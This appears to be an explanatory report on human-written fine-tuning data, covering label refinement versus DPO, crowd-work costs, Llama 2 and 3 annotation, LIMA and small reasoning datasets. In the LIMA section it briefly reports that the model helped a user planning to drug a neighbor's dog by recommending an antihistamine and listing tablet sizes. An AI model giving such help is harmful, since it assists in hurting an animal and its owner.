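The researchers hired workers through the crowd platform CloudResearch Connect to answer 1,000 randomly chosen Alpaca instructions. Each worker had 15 instructions and one to two minutes for each, and could not use a search engine or chatbot. The researchers set the time limit to get unreliable answers, like those people give when they have to demonstrate tasks that are too hard for them.

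Three screening questions were mixed in with each worker's 15. Workers had to count the Rs in "strawberry", work out how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, and suggest a dish made from eggs, tomatoes, salt and oil, with the steps for cooking it. Questions like these identify people who aren't paying attention, but not people who don't know the subject. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps.

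Iterative label refinement then works in rounds:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it was not trained on. On its own training prompts, it would tend to repeat mistakes it had memorized.
3. Show a person the existing answer and the new one, and ask which is better.
4. Replace the existing answer if the person prefers the new one. The human study allowed at most 10% of the answers to change in a round, starting with the choices people were most confident about.
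5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole revised dataset, then repeat.

The method can work because a model trained on unreliable answers often makes fewer mistakes than the people or models that wrote them. The person comparing answers doesn't have to be very reliable either. Suppose that, among 1,000 pairs, only the new answer is right in 150 and only the old one is right in 100. Someone who picks the right answer 70% of the time will make 105 repairs and introduce 30 errors, for a net gain of 75 correct answers. More generally, if B answers could be repaired, A could be spoiled, and the person is right with probability q, the net gain is

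`qB − (1 − q)A`

If B is larger than A, even random choices give a small gain. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking anybody, performance fell on every task, though by the same arithmetic it should have risen. This may be because training on unchecked model output degrades a model over time. People's choices were therefore necessary, even when they were often wrong.

The comparisons also took less time than writing answers. At the pace the researchers set, 1,000 answers take 17 to 33 hours to write, and 1,000 comparisons take 8 to 17 hours.

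#### Results against preference training

Ye and colleagues compared this method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, DPO reduces the loss

`−log σ(β[log(p(y_chosen)/p_SFT(y_chosen)) − log(p(y_rejected)/p_SFT(y_rejected))])`

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and p_SFT is the probability that the SFT model it started from gives the same answer. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the SFT model.

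Each method trained Llama 3 70B for two rounds, with 1,000 new human comparisons per round. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers to a standard set of instructions. Label refinement improved the model quickly and steadily. DPO improved it slowly when β was large, but when β was small the model improved quickly and then stalled.

The researchers also ran simulations on math problems, database queries and safe instruction-following, with small models standing in for the unreliable annotators. Label refinement performed best in all four set-ups. In one, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model on school math problems, and the larger model's accuracy after each round was as follows:

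| Round | Label refinement | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 34.1% |

The gap grew to nearly four percentage points, although label refinement also did worse in the last round. Three variants of DPO, including versions designed for noisy comparisons, did little better than the original, and the best peaked at 36.0%.

The likely explanation is that DPO has no good value of β when the demonstrations are unreliable. A model that has learned many errors during SFT has to change a lot to lose them, which requires a small β. But with a small β the model also learns the annotators' mistakes from the comparisons, and performance eventually falls. A large β limits that damage but keeps the model close to the SFT model, including its errors. Label refinement avoids this tradeoff by restarting from the pretrained model each round, so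 the model doesn't retain errors that people have removed from the data. With perfect comparisons, DPO did improve the model, and smaller values of β worked better.

A buyer with good demonstrations therefore has less reason to use the method. When both demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well without label refinement. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so their result may not apply to RLHF with a separate reward model.

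The human study was also easier than the problem it was meant to imitate. Its results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still recognize a good answer in under a minute. People who lack knowledge rather than time might not recognize a good answer either. Workers also chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the gains may shrink if the process continues. GPT-4o, as the judge, may have scored model-written answers higher for their style, and label refinement adds such answers to the training data.

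### What usable crowd work costs

Recent studies give some idea of how much crowd work buyers have to discard, but they cover labels, not long written answers. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) hired 41 Prolific workers who reported expertise in English, at £15 an hour, to label whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of them, which raised the cost of the crowd's labels from $40.98 to $93.33 per 100, because all 41 had been paid.

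The 56% discard rate is largely a result of the selection rule, which discards at least half of any group, however good its work. Hartmann first excluded everyone who did worse than chance on comments that could be understood only by opening the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest.

Hartmann concludes that seven local students were cheaper per usable label, at $68.75 per 100. But that figure counts all the students' work as usable, and only two of the seven passed the same selection rule. Applying the rule to them would raise their cost to about $241 per 100. The rule may also have been a poor test of quality, since the 20 people it kept averaged 78.5% accuracy and the seven students averaged 80.8%. Prolific's own filter did no better, since workers who reported expertise in English scored 68.5% and those who didn't scored 69.0%.

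Combining people's answers worked better than selecting people. A majority vote of the students and the self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time. Voting works for labels because many people choose from the same three options. A buyer can't take a majority vote among ten explanations of how to build a campfire, but people can rank them, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did.

How well a crowd performs also depends on the form of the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), Prolific workers labeled sentences from German restaurant reviews for £9 an hour. Having three workers label each sentence cost £0.41 per sentence. In the easier task, they chose topics, such as food or service, and said whether the reviewer was positive or negative about each. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words naming what was being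 reviewed. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the workers scored 79 on the easier task and 32 on the harder one. Some marked far too much text, and others split a single phrase into several pieces. The researchers could not rule out that some workers had used a language model despite instructions not to.

The researchers then trained the same model on labels from different sources. On the easier task, where workers only had to choose from a list, the model scored 85.6 when trained on the crowd's labels and 86.4 when trained on an expert's. On the harder task, where workers had to mark the text themselves, the scores were 65.5 and 71.5. Part of that larger gap may come from conventions about where a phrase begins and ends, which the expert knew better than the crowd. The gap could be even wider for demonstrations, because writing a whole answer involves many more choices than marking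 a phrase, but Donhauser and colleagues did not test that.

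## Llama 2: 27,540 vendor-written examples in place of millions

When Meta began work on Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its 2023 model Llama 2, its researchers did not know whether they needed 100,000 examples of human data, a million or 10 million. Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the Latent Space podcast in 2024 that competitors had published no details. The team had an annotation budget "in millions of dollars" and had to decide how to divide it between demonstrations and comparisons.

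Meta started supervised fine-tuning with free public data from the same family as FLAN, which OpenAI's own demonstrations had outperformed. *Llama 2* reports that many outside datasets lacked diversity and quality, particularly for conversation. The team set aside millions of examples from these datasets and commissioned several thousand from vendors instead, and results "notably improved". It stopped at 27,540 after finding that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. Meta described this as similar to the finding of LIMA, which used only 1,000 examples.

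Meta published no scores from before and after this change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Its cause is also uncertain. The commissioned answers may have been better written, but they were also conversations, which the model was designed to have. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for its result against FLAN. A developer whose users mostly want text classified might have had less reason to discard the public data.

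The 27,540 demonstrations were also enough only for a narrow goal. Scialom said that Meta concentrated on helpfulness and following instructions, and bought no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English. Within months, other developers released open models that were better at reasoning, math and coding, mostly because they were trained on GPT-4's output. Small amounts of data did have a large effect on some narrow skills. Meta collected 1,000 demonstrations about time, and dozens of manual tests suggested that the model had learned to organize its knowledge by date.

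### Choosing the writers and checking their answers

Candidates took four tests before they could work on the project.

| Test | What the candidate did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two answers to write | 80% agreement with Meta, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
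| Judging quality | 31 questions that involved grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average above 4 |

OpenAI asked for 75% agreement with its researchers, whereas Meta asked for 80% on one test and at least 27 out of 31, or 87%, on another. Meta also tested writing more thoroughly, since candidates had to write at least eight answers to pass. In the last test, candidates chose which prompts to answer, so they could avoid subjects they didn't know. This resembled the job, in which annotators wrote their own prompts, but it may also have skewed the dataset towards subjects they found easy.

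Meta asked annotators for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. When a prompt could lead to a harmful answer, they had to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, the reverse of OpenAI's instruction to the InstructGPT annotators.

A team of content managers then read the answers. They approved an answer only if it fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, had no writing errors and did not promote crime, danger, abuse or sexually explicit material. If it needed only small changes to grammar, structure or style, they could make them and approve it. If it needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback for the annotator. None of the four criteria concerns factual accuracy, so a well-written answer with a wrong date could have met them all.

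Letting reviewers edit can lower the cost per accepted demonstration. In the invented vendor example from the first section, writing and reviewing cost $40.63 per accepted answer, excluding set-up costs. Fixing a rejected answer is worthwhile if it costs less than that, so a reviewer paid $60 an hour could spend up to about 40 minutes on it. Meta does not report its acceptance rate or the share of answers its reviewers edited.

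### Different vendors, different models

Meta found that models trained on data from different vendors and platforms differed markedly, and concluded that buyers need to check the data even when a vendor manages the work.

*Llama 2* does not name the vendors, give their prices or report how much the resulting models differed. It also does not describe a controlled comparison, in which each vendor would answer the same prompts under the same instructions and Meta would train identical models on equal amounts of each vendor's data. Without one, a vendor could look worse because it received harder work or started before the guidelines had settled. Kohlenberg and colleagues held the task and the model fixed in their study of product reviews, and data from their two vendors still produced different results. So Meta's finding is credible, but a buyer cannot use it to decide how much extra to pay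 for a better vendor.

A buyer can run a small version of the missing experiment by sending the same few hundred prompts to each candidate vendor, then training a copy of the model on each set of answers. The buyer can then compare how the trained models perform, which reading the answers may not predict.

### The check of 180 answers

To check the quality of its data, Meta compared the human and model answers for 180 examples by hand. To the researchers' surprise, the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators', so Meta decided to put more of its annotation effort into preference comparisons.

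In the Latent Space interview, Scialom makes a much stronger claim than the paper's "often competitive". He had planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations and a small number of comparisons, mainly because everyone else was using demonstrations. In an evaluation a few weeks into the project, the model's answer was better than the annotator's "most of the time". He first suspected that the annotators were bad, but after looking at the answers he concluded that the model was good. He was speaking a year after Llama 2's release, so the paper's wording is safer to rely on.

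A sample of 180 is large enough for a rough overall figure but too small to compare subjects. If the model had matched the annotators in half the cases, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the whole sample. With ten subjects and 18 examples in each, the margin would be about 23 points for each subject, so the check could have missed that the model was much worse than people at, say, legal questions.

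The design of the check matters more than its size, but Meta does not say how many of the model's answers were competitive, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which answers came from people. It also doesn't say whether the model had trained on the same prompts. If it had, it might have repeated what it learned from the annotators' answers.

Even a perfect version of this check would not show that more demonstrations were useless. A model can match its annotators on typical prompts and still fail on subjects that the training data barely covers. Meta could have tested whether more demonstrations helped by training models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 of them and checking whether performance was still rising. It published a test like that for comparisons but not for demonstrations. In that test, the reward models' accuracy was still improving with all the data collected so far. The 180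 examples were a reasonable basis for changing the next few weeks' orders, but not for a general conclusion about demonstrations.

Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. It described reinforcement learning as cost-effective but gave no prices, and the change may not have reduced its total spending. At the invented vendor's price of $45.63 each, 27,540 demonstrations would cost $1.26 million. The comparisons would cost more than that in total if Meta paid over 89 cents for each one.

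### Meta's case for comparisons

Many of the researchers had initially preferred demonstrations for the extra information they carry. *Llama 2* explains why they changed their minds:

1. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and some of their answers are poor.
2. SFT teaches the model to reproduce this whole range, including the poor answers.
3. The best annotators' writing ability limits how good the model can become.
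4. People are probably more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them, so a reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores.
5. People can recognize an answer that is better than any they could write, so comparisons can take the model beyond its annotators.

Annotators probably vary, and the differences between vendors support this, but Meta reports no measure of the variation. Its content managers were supposed to remove poor answers before training. If many got through, Meta could also have made the review stricter.

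SFT reproduces the range of its data, as the loss function implies. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the characters, settings and other features varied. The fine-tuned models' stories varied less than those of the pretrained models they came from. The closer a model's fit to its fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced the variety further. Springer and colleagues conclude that SFT passes on the narrow range of content in the dataset. This supports Meta's view of what SFT copies, but Meta worried about a few bad answers, while this finding implies that even good answers would make a model repetitive if they were too alike.

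Meta's observations weaken the claim that the annotators' skill limits the model. The SFT model already rivaled the annotators in the check of 180 examples. After training on a few thousand safety demonstrations, it often wrote safe answers that were more detailed than an average annotator's, and Meta then switched entirely to RLHF for safety. A fine-tuned model also draws on its pretraining, so it can combine an annotator's style with knowledge the annotator lacks. The best annotators may still have written better answers than the model, since Meta compared it with typical ones. Even if annotators do set a limit, a buyer can raise it by hiring better writers or replacing weak answers. Ye and colleagues got better results by using comparisons to repair unreliable demonstrations than by training on the comparisons directly.

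Meta measured how well people agreed when they judged finished models, but not whether people are more consistent at comparing answers than at writing them. Three people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Safety ratings were more consistent, at 0.70 to 0.95.

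The reward models also had difficulty with close calls. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each reward model scored the annotator's chosen answer higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
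| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Comparisons therefore work well for teaching a model to avoid clearly worse answers. They provide much less guidance when both answers are similar, which is likely to happen more often as the model's bad answers become rare. Meta argued that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the model.

The claim that people judge better than they write is convincing for some tasks. Scialom, using the example of a haiku about language models, said he is terrible at writing poems but can tell which of two he prefers. His other example, doctors choosing the better of two diagnoses, works only because doctors have the expertise to judge. He also said that even in code, when both of the model's answers are very bad, it is better to have a person correct one of them.

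RLHF produced a competitive assistant. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called the rest ties, although the prompts included no coding or reasoning. But Meta did not train a comparison model by spending the same money on demonstrations instead. When the podcast's host asked how much of the improvement came from RLHF rather than SFT, Scialom answered "100% to RLHF", then added that RLHF cannot start without a model that has already learned to chat.

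Meta still trained the model by imitation after moving to comparisons. For most of the project, its form of RLHF was rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on that answer much as it would on an annotator's demonstration. Only the last version added a more conventional reinforcement learning method.

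Meta trained the third version only on answers written by the second, and it became worse at rhyming. Meta reported that adding back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed such problems.

### What people still wrote for Llama 3

Meta took this approach much further with Llama 3. To begin training Llama 3 as an assistant, it needed a model that could already hold a conversation. Scialom reasoned that new human answers would be worse than Llama 2's, so his team used Llama 2 to generate the answers instead. He told Latent Space that Llama 3's post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, had "almost" no human-written answers. The podcast's written summary leaves "almost" out of the quote, which overstates his claim.

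*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons and new SFT data. For a typical prompt from an annotator, the latest model generated 10 to 30 answers and a reward model selected one. People contributed more to some kinds of data than to others.

| Kind of data | Where the answers came from | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| General English | Best of 10 to 30 model answers | Prompts, comparisons and edits |
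| Code | Over 2.7 million synthetic examples, plus selected model answers | Prompts and annotations, collected with a specialist coding model |
| Math and reasoning | Model-written solutions, filtered for correctness | Prompts for skills the model lacked |
| Other languages | 44.2% adapted from existing language tasks, 34.6% translated reasoning data, 18.8% selected model answers | 2.4% annotated by linguists and native speakers |
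| Long documents | Mostly written by earlier versions of Llama 3 | Very little, because reading the documents was too slow and tedious |
| Using tools, such as search | Synthetic examples, then messages that people chose or edited | Choices between messages, and corrections |
| Safety | Mainly people working for vendors, plus synthetic examples | Prompts and carefully written answers |

Editing became an important form of human writing. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could improve it themselves or give the model feedback and have it try again. The reward model then learned to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. For conversations involving tools, annotators judged one message at a time. If both versions had major problems, the annotator rewrote one, and the conversation continued from the corrected version. Editing takes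 less effort than writing a full answer and directly corrects what the model got wrong. It may also preserve the model's structure and style, since annotators have little reason to rewrite passages that are merely ordinary.

Llama 2 had revealed the problem of weak comparisons, so Meta also kept a comparison only if the annotator had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better".

Meta acknowledged that intensive human annotation could in theory fix its model's coding errors, but it used model-written examples because they were cheaper, easier to produce in bulk and not limited by annotators' expertise. Training the largest model on its own code did not help, and could even make it worse. Meta then checked each program for errors, ran it against tests and had the model revise what failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Most kinds of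 writing can't be tested this way, so developers have to rely on the judgment of people or of another model.

For much of the rest, Meta used models to do the work that content managers had done for Llama 2. It kept an answer if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it full marks. The two methods often gave different results, and using both identified more of the good answers. Researchers also wrote rules to correct recurring problems such as too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies.

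Safety was the main exception. For Llama 2, Meta had stopped buying safety demonstrations after a few thousand. For Llama 3, it again used mostly human-written safety data and found SFT highly effective, provided the mix of dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them was right. The vendors' work still contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where the policy was subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check it. People may have remained useful for safety data because each company sets its own safety policy, and an earlier model's answers cannot be relied on to follow it.

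### Published training recipes in 2026

Other companies made this change too. *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter from the time of Llama 3.1, found that Apple, Meta and Nvidia all used synthetic data, human preference labels, repeated rounds of training and heavy filtering.

Four technical reports from 2026 describe SFT data that came largely from existing datasets or from models, and people labeled at most some of it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a general-purpose model whose SFT data came mainly from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, supplemented with other collected data and synthetic examples. For tasks where the model acts over many steps, a preliminary version of the model helped find the decisions that led to failure.

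*IndustryLLM* (2026), on a model for industrial purchasing, started from a public dataset and replaced the answer to each prompt with the best of four new ones written by a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Max-thinking. Filters picked the best by scoring correctness, quality of explanation and density of reasoning. In Llama 2's review, a person made that kind of decision about each answer.

*Xuanwu* (2026) describes a content-moderation model whose developers had about eight million raw examples and judged that annotating them all by hand would be prohibitively expensive. So they used other models to cross-check the data, and in one case kept about 70,000 of 840,000 examples.

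The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, used volunteers to check an automatic classifier. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the volunteers labeled a representative sample of the instruction data. The developers used those labels to test and calibrate the classifier, which then labeled the whole dataset. A few people's judgments could therefore affect every example, but any consistent mistake in their labels would also affect the whole dataset.

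These four reports suggest that open developers can now build an assistant without commissioning their own human-written answers, but the sample is small and two of the models are specialized. Human writing may also enter indirectly, since ready-made datasets can include answers someone else paid for, and the models that generate new answers may themselves have been trained on human demonstrations. The reports also don't show what the leading closed developers buy. Still, Meta improved Llama 2 in 2023 by setting outside datasets aside, while three years later the developer of Motif 3 could use them as its main source.

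## LIMA: how far 1,000 curated examples go

Meta likened its 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 to the 1,000 used to train LIMA, a research model from earlier in 2023. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of whom also worked at Meta, wanted to find out how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining and how much from the training that follows. In *LIMA*, they trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor, on those 1,000 examples with ordinary SFT and no RLHF.

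### Where the examples came from

| Source | Examples | Mean answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

LIMA describes 250 of its 1,000 examples as manually written, but the researchers wrote only 200 of those answers themselves. The other 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers only edited some of them slightly. Members of online communities had already written the remaining 750 answers for one another.

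The researchers wanted varied prompts but answers in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. They took the highest-scoring questions in each Stack Exchange community, and the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They then used software to drop answers that were too short or too long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. In wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". They chose the Reddit stories by hand because popular posts there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it, a format that had improved the model in early trials.

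LIMA has 1,000 examples and InstructGPT has 14,378, but LIMA's answers are much longer. They total about 685,000 tokens, compared with about 623,000 for InstructGPT. More than half of LIMA's answer text came from wikiHow, and only about a tenth from the researchers.

### How LIMA compared with other assistants

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They could also say that neither answer was significantly better.

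| Other assistant | LIMA better or tied | Other assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

LIMA, trained on 1,000 examples, also beat a copy of LLaMA that the researchers had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples. Workers still preferred GPT-4 to LIMA more often than not.

The test may have favored LIMA, because LIMA's researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts. One group wrote prompts for training and another for the test, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had talked beforehand and that their shared assumptions are visible in the data. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged 25 excellent and found that six did not do what the prompt asked.

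The LIMA paper tested which features of the data mattered by training 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and having ChatGPT grade their answers from 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score 0.5 points higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** The filtered Stack Exchange answers also worked significantly better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were well written but all answered "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, so variety may not be the only cause.
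- **Quantity:** Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange answers brought no improvement.

The quantity test covered only more data of the same kind, because all the extra examples came from one website. The grading instructions also reserved the top score for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grades mentioned accuracy. A model that learned to get more facts right might therefore not have scored higher.

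Adding a few examples of a different kind did help. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and when the researchers chatted with the model, 15 of its 42 replies failed. After they added 30 conversations, only one of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with formatting requirements similarly taught the model to follow an outline. The researchers chose which examples to add by testing the model to find what it did badly.

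LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to drug a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and listed the tablet sizes.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's performance with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the pretrained model can already continue a text in many ways, including as a helpful expert, and fine-tuning mainly selects that way of writing. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to fine-tune it.

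LIMA's quality test supports a weaker claim, that careful selection reduces the number of examples a developer needs. That could be true even if fine-tuning teaches new skills, since well-chosen examples might teach them faster. The 30 conversations are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they seem too few to have taught the model how conversation works.

#### Does more data stop helping?

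Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested models on tasks with objectively correct answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for math, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

`P ∝ D^(1/b)`

where b depends on the task and model. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, so each further gain of that size would take twice as much data as the one before. The pattern has to end somewhere, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

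The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. The study came from Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more data helps, but the researchers used standard tests, so others can easily check the result.

One of its comparisons shows how misleading a preference test can be. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new math problems and the math version solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing their answers with LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24% of the time. LIMA's comparisons with other assistants also relied on preferences, so they are good evidence about tone and presentation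 but weak evidence about skill.

Improvement with more data doesn't prove that fine-tuning creates a skill, however. It may take many examples to bring out something the model already learned in pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute continues because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They measure instead how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. Let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ on task T, and C(T_δ | θ) the length of the shortest one that can also use the model's weights, θ. The program has to contain any training examples, prompts or changes to the weights that it uses. The hypothesis then becomes

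`for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small`

Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for the pretrained Olmo3 32B to solve 72.2% of school math problems. Without help, none of the pretrained models in the study had solved more than 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3's score to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving at math until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

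This makes the two sets of results compatible, because the first large gain can require very little information while the last few points can require a great deal. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how long a "small" program can be.

Two papers challenge the hypothesis in its strict form by suggesting that later training does more than select a format, but they disagree about which kind of training adds ability. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a little SFT taught the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning was limited by what the pretrained model could already do, but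 that a model that imitated the long reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, could go beyond that limit.

#### Does the selection have to be careful?

Hand-picking may matter less than LIMA's results suggest. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and another on LIMA's examples. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on long answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA-trained one in 28.3%. Both models wrote answers of similar length, so any preference GPT-4 has for long answers probably doesn't explain the gap. However, no people judged this pair of models, and the result may depend on the training settings. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) compared the same two datasets under many settings, and only some of those settings gave conclusive results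 on all three of its tests.

Software can also select examples for quality. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024), 1,000 examples selected this way matched or beat LIMA's manually curated ones, and 10,000 did better still.

### Small datasets for reasoning

In 2025, researchers applied LIMA's idea to difficult math, where models now write out long reasoning before answering. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 questions in *s1*, and Ye, Huang and colleagues used 817 in *LIMO*. People wrote nearly all of LIMA's answers, but stronger models wrote most of the answers in these datasets. Google's Gemini wrote the answers in s1. Ye, Huang and colleagues considered solutions by both human experts and models, but *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as the main source of LIMO's answers.

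| | LIMA | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 817 |
| Main source of answers | People | Gemini | QwQ-32B and other models |
| Starting model | LLaMA 65B, pretrained only | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Total tokens | About 0.75 million | About 5.1 million | About 5.8 million |

Example counts understate how much training data is behind the newer results. LIMO has 817 examples to LIMA's 1,000, but nearly eight times as much text. Its starting model had also already learned to follow instructions from someone else's fine-tuning data, which isn't counted in the 817.

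Even so, the gains were large. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, s1's training raised the model's score from 26.7% to 50.0%. LIMO, which started from the same model but tested it differently, reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%. An older Qwen model with weaker pretraining in math reached only 10.0% after training on the LIMO examples. This fits the hypothesis that a model must already have the knowledge, though the two starting models probably also differed in their earlier fine-tuning.

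LIMO also outperformed much larger datasets, but mostly because of the kind of answer it contained. The same starting model scored 6.5% after training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection with shorter solutions, and 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It scored seven points higher than that after training on LIMO's 817 examples, so choosing good examples accounts for at most those seven points.

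The s1 study tested selection more directly. It had Gemini answer 59,029 questions, removed badly formatted ones and any that either of two smaller models could solve, then sampled questions from 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning in their answers.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Other competition math | PhD-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
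| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Selecting examples seems to have helped, but the gap between random and selected examples on the AIME was only four of 30 problems. On the other two tests, the difference was small enough to be chance. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that 1,000 randomly chosen examples from a strong model beat LIMO's and matched s1's. The choice of model to imitate may therefore matter more than the choice of examples.

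Researchers still disagree about how much more data helps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that performance leveled off after 1,000 examples. But a DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5-32B and trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, well above s1. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it. Other developers still build large reasoning datasets, with up to 1.4 million examples according to *MiroMind-M1* (2025).

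#### When people write the reasoning

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), mainly from Nvidia, used human-written solutions instead. They asked former math competitors to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in detail, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the results. The model scored 5.5% on 256 competition problems, compared with 19.3% when it was trained on QwQ's solutions to the same 50 problems.

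The volunteers revised their solutions three times, adding labeled stages and false starts, working through simpler cases, and putting the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of this helped, and the final version scored 4.5%. Fifty of QwQ's solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as its correct ones, so correctness did not explain the gap either.

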